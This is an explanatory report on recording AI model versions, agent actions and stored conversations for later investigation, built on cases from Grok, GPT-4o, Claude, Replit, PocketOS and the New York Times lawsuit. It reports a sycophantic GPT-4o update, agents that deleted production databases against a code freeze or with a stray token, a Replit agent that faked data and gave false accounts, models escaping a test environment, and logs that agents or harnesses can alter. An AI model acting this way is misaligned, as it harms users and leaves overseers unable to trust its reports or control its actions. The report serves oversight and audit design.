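The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that one of the lines xAI blamed for Grok's July fault was missing from the company's public prompt history. xAI was updating that history by hand, and he suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Even automatic updates might have missed the cause of the fault unless they included the full text that reached the model, with anything other code had added.

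When xAI did publish a change, outsiders could follow it closely. Later in July, the company found that Grok sometimes searched for what Musk had said when asked for its own opinion. Willison (2025) could link to the dated entry in which xAI told Grok to rely on its own analysis.

Most companies publish no such history. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) covers eight developers, and only Anthropic and xAI shared their system prompts. Anthropic's published prompts omit some tool descriptions and do not apply to businesses that use Claude through its API.

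### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the change to post-training, when a developer adjusts the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which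 had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. It is harder to test than xAI's, because OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the reward signal, which takes far longer than deleting a line from a prompt. OpenAI did not report doing so.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, and by Sunday it had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, then started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It could restore that version because it still had the old weights.

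Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although its automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked it. The company launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. An approval record containing only a name and a date would have omitted the testers' doubts, which turned out to be the most useful evidence the company had.

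Outsiders had less information, and OpenAI admitted that its release notes didn't describe the update in enough detail. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year without changing the model's name. A researcher who saved a conversation labelled "GPT-4o, 28 April" could not tell from the label whether it came from the weights that produced flattering answers, running with the emergency prompt, or from the restored weights.

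A product name does not identify a specific model version. A label such as "latest" is even less informative, because it is meant to point to a new version after each release. If a deployer records only the label, its log will accurately show what it requested but not which version it received.

### Claude's three faults

Anthropic took much longer to find its problem. Users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, the company opened an investigation in late August, and it made the last of its reported rollbacks on 12 September. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults:

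| Fault | Began | Known effects | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Deployed from 4 September |
| A wrong setting on servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters and obvious coding errors in some answers from three models | 2 September |
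| New code for choosing tokens triggered a fault in the TPU compiler, which translates programs into chip instructions | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

Anthropic's account gives two different dates for the start of the compiler fault, which is a small example of why deployment times should come from an automatic log.

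The routing fault became much worse on 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. For customers using Claude through other companies, misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

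The history of the compiler fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic discovered that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Parts of the calculation ran at different levels of precision, so they could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it the following August because they believed their new code had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. A better change log might not have helped, because the engineers didn't know about the second fault when they wrote the workaround.

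Anthropic's usual tests missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also said its privacy controls limit how and when engineers can see users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The controls protected users but kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the faults.

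Anthropic clearly had deployment records, because it could later date the changes and calculate how many requests were misrouted. It lacked "a clear way to connect" users' complaints to its recent changes. It might have made that connection without reading anyone's messages if each reply had carried an identifier for the server group, chip and software that produced it. Engineers could then have checked whether a disproportionate share of complaints concerned replies from the long-input servers. Identifiers would have been less useful for the stray Thai characters, which show up only in the text. Anthropic has added automatic tests for those to its deployment process.

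Customers also had to wait to learn whether the faults had affected them. Anthropic did not add Opus 3 to the affected models in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), until 12 September, more than two weeks after the faulty code went live.

### What to record about a version

A sufficient version record would have to cover all of these causes:

| What to record | Where it mattered |
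|---|---|
| A hash of the weights that the server loaded | Telling GPT-4o's April update from the versions before and after it |
| The full configuration, including text that other code adds to the prompt | Grok's old instructions in July |
| Serving software, compiler settings and type of chip | Claude's two TPU faults |
| Exact start and end times | All three companies |
| Share of traffic, by platform and server group | Claude's misrouted requests |
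| Who approved the change, on what evidence, and who objected | Grok's edit in May and the testers' doubts about GPT-4o |

Software can collect everything but the last row at each deployment and compute one identifier for the combination. If the system stores that identifier with every reply, an investigator can trace a complaint to the complete record. A provider could also give customers the identifier, so that they would learn that something had changed without seeing the provider's prompt or filters.

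### Model signing

A hash distinguishes one set of weights from another, but it does not show who published them. A developer can show this by signing the model. In the method described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), software lists the hash of every file in the package, which can include weights, configuration files and datasets. The developer signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the files came from the developer and have not been altered since.

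Signing a model's files protects against someone replacing them on their way from the developer to the server. It would not have prevented any of the 2025 incidents. OpenAI could have validly signed its flattering model, other code added Grok's old instructions while the system was running, and Claude's faults lay outside the weights.

It also works only if somebody checks the signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines how servers fetch models under Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines. They usually download the weights from an address whose contents can change, without checking them against anything. The chip maker NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but operators still have to verify them by hand when they deploy them. In Kliukovkin's tests, computing the hash during the download added less than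 0.1 per cent to delivery time, while a separate check afterwards added up to 53 per cent.

The files may also change legitimately after the developer signs them. Many people run quantised models, which store the weights at lower precision to make the files smaller. A quantised file has a different hash, so the original signature does not apply to it. Whoever made it can sign it, but that signature would not prove that the file is a faithful copy of the original.

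Other people could check by repeating the conversion if they knew exactly how it was done. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of such files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. None recorded the compiler, chip architecture and arithmetic settings used. The researchers tested four collections and could not reproduce any of the standard four-bit versions from the published details. After supplying two missing details, they matched seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. The exception came from an older release of the conversion software, whose output also depended on which processor instructions it used. An unrecorded setting can therefore sometimes be worked out later, but it would be easier for the publisher to record it in the first place.

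A customer who rents a model never receives its files, so they cannot hash them. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif proposes that providers sign each answer along with details of the model that produced it. The customer could then hold the provider to that signed statement, though a provider that secretly substituted a cheaper model might also sign a false one.

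### Why replay can still fail

Even a perfect version record does not guarantee that a rerun will return the original answer. In the Thinking Machines experiment at temperature zero, 1,000 runs produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. A rerun would therefore have had about an 8 per cent chance of reproducing even that answer word for word. Short replies are more likely to be reproduced because they leave less room to diverge.

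The differences come from rounding in sums whose order varies with the server's traffic. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because it rounds the first sum to 10²⁰. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The same server would give the same answer if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but the company would need a record of what its other customers were asking at that moment to recreate that set.

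The alternative is to fix the order of the sums, as Thinking Machines did. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely available program for serving models, built on that work. The fix does not guarantee the same result on a different chip or software version, so the investigator would still need to know which ones were used. At temperatures above zero, where the model picks tokens partly at random, they would also need the random numbers or the seed that generated them.

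Replay can be informative without reproducing an answer word for word, as xAI's ablations showed. But failing to reproduce a fault does not prove there was none. Anthropic's compiler fault appeared or disappeared depending on the batch size and on whether debugging tools were on. The company could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

### Keeping retired weights

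All of these tests require the model's weights. A company that deletes an old model cannot recreate it by repeating the same training, because small differences in the calculations would produce different weights. A complaint may arrive long after the company has moved its users to a newer model.

On 4 November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of those in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives four reasons: some users value particular models, researchers want to study old ones, models may have interests of their own, and some have behaved badly in tests when facing replacement. Keeping the weights also helps with investigating past incidents, though Anthropic doesn't list this as a reason.

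Anthropic calls storing the weights a "small and low-cost first step". Keeping a model available to users is more expensive because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models in service. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company retired the model in January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers, and to others on request. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for every model. But an investigator needs only a stored copy that the company can load.

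The promise has limits as an audit measure. It lapses if Anthropic closes, and Mowshowitz suggests in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* arranging for someone else to take over the weights in that case. It also covers only the weights. To recreate the faults of August 2025, Anthropic would also need the faulty compiler and server settings.

The main argument against preserving model weights is security. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom imagines a company discovering after release that its model can help people build biological weapons. If the company keeps the weights, an outsider could steal them, or an AI system could copy them out. He thinks this is plausible enough that Anthropic should not have promised unconditionally to preserve its models' weights.

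A reader of his essay proposed keeping such a model offline in a high-security facility for a limited period, so that researchers could study it before deleting it. This would preserve the evidence while investigators need it and reduce, but not eliminate, the risk of theft. Most retired models are much less dangerous, because the public could use them until recently, and storing them offline seems well worth the cost. If a company has to destroy a dangerous model, it can keep the hash, the configuration and the test results. Investigators could then identify a stolen copy but could no longer test why the model behaved as it did.

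## Agents that delete databases, and logs that show tampering

To explain how an AI agent came to delete a company's data, investigators need to know what the agent had read, which commands it ran and what it had permission to do, as well as the model version. After two such incidents, in July 2025 and April 2026, the agents wrote their own explanations, which were partly wrong.

### The Replit agent

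Replit is an online service whose AI agent builds software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything without permission, and by SaaStr's count he had warned it eleven times in capital letters. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the app's production database, which held the live data.

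When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and scored the damage at 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. It also told him that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state because it had destroyed every version. He tried anyway, and on 19 July he posted that the rollback had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). Replit's documentation already said that a rollback reverses database changes, The Stack found. SaaStr attributes the false answer to the agent's lack of access to that documentation.

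Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. SaaStr learned that the development and live versions of its app had shared one database, and Replit began separating the two within days. These facts do not depend on the agent's output, but the reported size of the loss may. Tom's Hardware attributes the usual figures, 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, to the agent, and SaaStr repeats them without saying whether anyone counted separately. The same agent had produced false test reports and a database of 4,000 fictional people.

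SaaStr's account also repeats that the agent "panicked", and says this happened after its database queries came back empty. According to NDTV, Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", so Replit evidently did not think the agent's explanation was sufficient.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, the agent was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one request to Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The request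 deleted a storage volume in nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the request carried a valid token with access to the whole account, and that Railway's server handled it like a developer's command or an automated script.

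Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had not read Railway's documentation. It also listed the rules it had broken. Crane called this a confession and treated it as evidence of what happened. But the model wrote it afterward, in answer to a question, so it is at best a clue. A log of the pages the agent opened could show whether it had read the documentation, but no log could confirm that it had guessed.

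Crane believed the backups were gone too because, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes them. He restored a three-month-old copy and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. But Railway also kept backups offsite, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on screen. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that by 30 April both Crane and Railway said the data was back. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost*, an employee also told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that deletion by this route was immediate and permanent. Railway (2026) has since added a 48-hour delay during which customers can undo a deletion.

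| Question | What the agent wrote | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Could SaaStr recover its data? | No, every version was gone | The rollback worked |
| Why did the Replit agent delete it? | It "panicked" | Nothing that could confirm this |
| What did the PocketOS agent delete? | A database volume | Railway confirms a valid request to delete a production volume |
| How did it get access? | Its published statement does not mention this | A token on the user's machine, with access to the whole account |
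| Why did it delete the volume? | It guessed that only staging would change | The command identifies the volume but gives no reason |
| Was the deletion irreversible? | Yes | Railway recovered the data |

### What an action log should hold

The disputed points show that an action log should keep the context the agent had. With that record, SaaStr could check whether the context still included the freeze instruction when the agent deleted the data, and PocketOS could identify the file that contained the token.

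The log should also hold each tool call exactly as the agent sent it, with the result. Crane could publish the command, but it identified the volume without showing whether it belonged to staging or production. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) therefore records the environment as well. Each entry also includes the action the model proposed, any policy check, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the code versions, and any other agent that delegated the task. The system leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because it varies between models and may be private.

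The log should record a token's permissions separately, because they may be much broader than its purpose. It should also name the agent and the person it acted for. Railway could tell which account the PocketOS token belonged to, but it could not tell from the token alone whether a person, a script or an agent had used it. An agent with its own login, like the ones BNY gives its "digital employees", would be easier to identify.

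Approvals are easy to record wrongly. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm whose policy requires a person to approve each recipient and attachment before its agent emails a document outside the firm. For one email, the records from the agent, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway all match. The server recorded the approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the approved file to the approved recipient four seconds later. For another email, the agent's chat window recorded a click on "confirm", but the server had issued no permission. The click shows that somebody using that account confirmed something, but not that they approved that file for that recipient.

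Zhao would tie each approval to the exact details of the action. Under that rule, permission to fix a credential at PocketOS would not have covered deleting a volume. A person could still approve several named documents at once, which avoids sending people so many requests that they learn to approve them without reading. Even a precise approval cannot show what the person understood when they gave it.

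The log should also include actions that were not carried out. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) recommends recording every action that a policy blocked, that is waiting for approval, or that the agent abandoned. Without such a record, an investigator may be unable to tell a blocked deletion from a gap in the log.

Crane and Lemkin noticed their incidents because the data had vanished, but other incidents do less visible damage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own past test runs for similar escapes. The earliest it found was from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar. If Anthropic had deleted those transcripts after 30 days, it could not have found that case by reading them.

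### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

Coding agents commonly save a transcript of each session, but *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) warns that an agent's own tools can modify these files. Instructing an agent to log its actions is no better, because the agent may act without logging. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that no action can take effect unless the system logs it.

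The harness, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools, can also lose events, and it usually writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the log in all of them. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, accepts a single tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and asks for one call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and nothing in the saved records showed that anything was missing.

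Careful reading often misses tampering. The researchers altered one item in a copy of each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to judge whether each record was genuine. The model that best told them apart flagged 49 per cent of the altered copies and 5 per cent of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37 per cent and 10 per cent respectively.

Dai and colleagues therefore kept a separate ledger outside the harness, recording the traffic with the model and the actions on the computer. They compared it with the harness's own record to find events that had been omitted or invented. On runs with rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes in a controlled environment, where the researchers could watch both the traffic and the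 actions.

An agent may find a way around the recorder. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that checks permissions and keeps the log on a separate machine, with no keys on the agent's side. This system would not have been enough at PocketOS if the agent could still find a Railway token on disk and contact Railway directly. The company would also have had to remove such tokens or get a record from Railway. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving a request issue a receipt for it. Railway was well placed to do this because the agent could not delete the volume without sending a request to its servers.

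The log's storage also needs separate access credentials. The PocketOS token worked across the whole Railway account, so the agent could also have deleted a log kept on another volume there. Unalterable storage of the kind brokers use would prevent entries from being deleted once they had arrived.

### A chain of three events

A hash chain makes a log tamper-evident by including each event's hash in the calculation of the next one. If H is the hash function, the hash of event number *i* is

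hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, eventᵢ)

and the first event uses an agreed starting value. The log below has three events, with invented hashes of three characters. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces 32 bytes.

| Number | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads a token from a file | 000 | 71c |
| 2 | Agent deletes the production volume | 71c | e04 |
| 3 | Server reports success | e04 | 2b9 |

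Suppose someone changes "production" to "staging" in event 2. An auditor who recomputes that event's hash gets, say, 8d5, which does not match the stored e04. The forger could replace e04 with 8d5 in that row, but event 3 would still list e04 as the previous hash, so the mismatch would move to event 3.

A forger who controls the whole file can still hide the change. The hash function is public and needs no secret, so they can put 8d5 into event 3 as well and recompute its hash, which becomes f16. The chain is now 71c, 8d5, f16, and every check succeeds. Nakrani (2026) acknowledges this weakness in *AuditWeave*, a small logging library built on such a chain.

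Removing the end of the log is even easier. If the forger deletes event 3, the first two rows still form a valid chain, and nothing in them shows that the server reported success.

An auditor who had kept a copy of the last hash, 2b9, would catch both tricks. A file ending in f16 cannot be the original, and a file ending in e04 is missing an event. The copy would show that the file had changed, but not which event the forger had rewritten.

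### Signatures, timestamps and Merkle trees

If the recorder signs each hash with a private key, a forger without the key cannot produce a valid signature for 8d5 or f16. The key must be somewhere the forger can't use it. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for systems with many agents, keeps its signing keys in a protected part of the processor. But the company that owns the key can still sign a rewritten log. Signatures also don't reveal that entries were deleted from the end of the log, because the signatures on the remaining entries are still valid.

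An outside timestamp addresses both problems. Under the standard RFC 3161, a company can send a hash to a timestamping authority, which returns a signed statement that the hash existed at that time. If PocketOS had obtained a timestamp for the hash 2b9 on Friday evening, it could not have obtained a Friday timestamp for f16 on Monday without the authority's help. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that auditors still have to trust the operator if the operator runs the log itself.

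The company could also throw away an inconvenient timestamp, so it should send timestamps to someone else on a fixed schedule. An auditor would then notice if one was missing. Events since the last timestamp remain unprotected. At one event per second and one timestamp per 100 events, up to 100 seconds of events are unprotected at any time.

A Merkle tree lets one timestamp cover many events and still allows an auditor to check a single event. Suppose four events have hashes A, B, C and D. Software hashes A and B together to get AB, hashes C and D together to get CD, and hashes AB with CD to get the root. The company timestamps only the root. To prove that the second event was in the log, it gives the auditor the event and the hashes A and CD. The auditor hashes the event to get B, hashes A with B to get AB, and hashes AB with CD. If the result matches the timestamped root, the event was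 in the log.

That proof needs two hashes for four events, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A proof for one event in a million (about 2^20) therefore takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a plain chain, checking an early event against the last hash could mean working through almost a million later entries. The Merkle proof also avoids showing the auditor what the other events contain. Certificate Transparency, a public system for logging the certificates that identify websites, already uses Merkle trees.

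Bindschaedler and colleagues put the roots on a public blockchain. Projecting from a test network at assumed prices, they estimate that recording 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Anyone can check a root on a public blockchain, so two companies in a dispute don't need to have agreed in advance on whom to trust. The researchers think a hash chain in unalterable storage is enough for records that only the company's own auditors use. Companies that can agree on an auditor beforehand may find a timestamping authority cheaper and simpler, so few of them are likely to need a blockchain.

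These methods can also keep private text out of the chain. aiAuthZ chains hashes of the contents and stores the contents separately in encrypted form. When the retention period ends, the system erases the contents, records the erasure, and can still verify the chain. Agent Flight Recorder gives each event its own decryption key, so a company can decrypt three events out of a thousand for an auditor. Its designers do not claim that destroying the keys satisfies the GDPR.

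### What the tests measured

Two of the 2026 systems published detailed measurements of their cost:

| System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | Record 10,000 simulated events, repeated 30 times | Median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging |
| AuditWeave | Record 10,000 events | 22 microseconds per event, against 0.24 for adding items to an unprotected list |
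| AuditWeave | Verify a chain of 100,000 events | 1.21 seconds |

A microsecond is a millionth of a second, so the delay is negligible, as it was for Nian and colleagues' checkpoint. Storage is also modest, since a million events at 512 bytes each would fill about half a gigabyte, though long tool outputs would add to that. Neither paper measures the work of routing every action through the recorder, which is probably a larger burden than the delay or the storage.

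AuditWeave detected all 2,000 alterations in a test that edited, reordered, deleted and inserted events. Nakrani presents this as a check that the software works as designed, and the test did not include a forger who recomputes the rest of the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in the log, deliberately including the last event. With a plain chain, their system missed only those at the last event. With Merkle trees added, it caught them at all ten positions. They also tested a forger who keeps two versions of the log to show to different people. Each version is consistent by itself, and the system detected the fraud only by comparing the log with a root already on the blockchain.

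Consistent log fields made the simulated incidents easier to investigate. A text search for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured log returned only the relevant one. The researchers planted the faults and wrote the questions, so real investigators may see a smaller benefit.

### Missing events and false entries

None of these methods proves that the recorder wrote down every event. Zhao shows this with two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with permission. In the other, it also sends a third without permission and leaves it out of the log. Both logs are identical, including their hashes and signatures, so no test of the log alone can establish that every email had permission. One unauthorised email would disprove that claim, but proving it requires evidence that the log includes every email sent.

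HANSARD narrows the gap by placing independent recorders at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation of tasks. Each recorder numbers its entries, so if entry 43 follows entry 41, an auditor knows that one is missing. The numbering cannot reveal an action on a channel that no recorder covers. Receipts have a similar weakness, because an owner who requests all receipts from a log cannot tell whether its operator has held one back. Notarized Agents suggests sending each receipt to several independent logs, so that a single dishonest operator cannot hide it.

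A second record may reveal a gap without explaining it. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have been using the account. The auditor can't tell which happened without something that identifies the sender, which Railway's token also lacked.

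These methods also don't prove that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one harness and then made the harness falsify its own record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence that the model had never written. All 28 records still passed the hash chain's verification. Similarly, Replit's agent falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database. If Replit had preserved their conversation in a perfect hash chain with outside timestamps, the log would prove that the agent made this claim, but not whether the claim was true.

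## Stored conversations: the ChatGPT court order and the DeepSeek leak

People tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages, and a complete interaction record preserves all of it. In January 2025 security researchers found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a log containing users' chats open to anyone on the internet. In May a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because those conversations might be evidence.

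### The preservation order

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft for copyright infringement in late 2023, and other news publishers have since joined the suit (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). The publishers object to OpenAI training on their articles and claim that ChatGPT repeats them in its answers. Stored conversations could show how often it does, but OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, so some of the evidence was being lost during the case.

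The publishers raised the problem in court in January 2025. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, at first refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. She asked whether it could set aside the chats of users who had requested deletion, or anonymise them. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it had not said whether it would set the chats aside without a court order. In an *Order* (Wang, 2025) of 13 May, she told the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

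According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most businesses that use OpenAI's models through its API. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or API customers whose contracts prevent OpenAI from storing their prompts. People on consumer plans therefore lost the control over deletion that exempt organisations kept.

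OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. In a second *Order* (Wang, 2025), three days after the first, she repeated a hypothetical she had put to the company in January, in which a user finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the chats. If people like that delete more often than others, the surviving chats will understate the copying, however many there are.

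In June OpenAI took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein. OpenAI's *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and said the company had to abandon its commitment to let users decide whether it kept their conversations. Stein upheld the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That was a good reason to check the deleted chats, but people delete conversations for many other reasons, and a sample would have been enough to find out whether the deleted chats differed from the rest.

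OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025 under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI agreed to keep the chats it had already stored, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to continue preserving chats from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains named by the publishers, most of them news sites. If the two sides had agreed in January to a hold limited to named accounts, it would have spared almost all users, but it would have missed the anonymous reader in Wang's example.

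### Twenty million chats

The publishers also asked for 120 million conversations that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way, and accepted its offer of 20 million with personal details removed. The sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out deleted and temporary chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. It therefore contains none of the chats that the preservation order had saved.

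In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025), filed that November, says the publishers had conceded that only 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of the 20 million chats, or 200 to 1,200, were potentially relevant. OpenAI called handing over the full sample one of the largest transfers of private personal information that a federal district court had ever ordered. Its second *Memorandum of Law* (2025), dated 10 December, also objected to giving the same chats to the authors suing in a related case.

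Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in an *Order* (Wang) of 7 November. She thought that removing personal details from the chats and limiting their use to the litigation protected users well enough. She also cited a California case in which a judge had ordered Anthropic to hand over a sample of five million records. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* objects that Anthropic had been willing to produce its chats and that this set no precedent for other companies.

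Stein upheld Wang's decision on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains his reasons. Chats that contain no copied articles can still be relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on how people generally use ChatGPT. Users had typed the chats into the service voluntarily, so they differed from the secret wiretaps to which OpenAI had compared them. No rule required Wang to choose the least intrusive method. Stein was reviewing her decision, not making it afresh, and ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his conclusion that her rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law".

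The judges were right that the irrelevant chats matter for calculating a rate, but the publishers did not need to read those chats to count them. The publishers did need to trust whoever ran the search, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding few matches. A neutral expert could have searched the full sample and released only the totals and the matching chats.

*Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argues that removing names from a chat does not always hide who wrote it. This happened in 2006, when AOL published about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of users' names, and New York Times reporters identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. Conversations are usually more revealing than searches. However, a court order binds the publishers' lawyers, whereas AOL put its data on the open web.

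To remove more detail, OpenAI used an AI tool that made over 19 billion redactions. In January 2026 Wang called the result "frankly mindboggling" (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). She reckoned this was more than a thousand redactions per chat. OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions a week later. In March she ordered OpenAI to hand over two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026, *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes*). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text.

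In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that it kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order and had to replace more than a million chats chosen for the sample because they no longer existed. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers also say OpenAI claimed for two years that it could not readily search its logs, although it already had the 78 million chats in searchable form with personal details removed. OpenAI had told the court that those chats came from the same body of data as the sample.

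OpenAI rejected the allegations as "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's formal response in August said the publishers had mischaracterised events and were attacking routine practice. The sanctions motion still appears to be undecided. In early November, the parties were also waiting for a ruling on whether the court could settle the main copyright claims without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

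An OpenAI engineer told the court that searching the compressed chats for particular content would require a custom system that the company did not have. OpenAI was therefore taking on the risk of holding tens of billions of private conversations in a form that was hard to use as evidence.

### Conversations as evidence of harm

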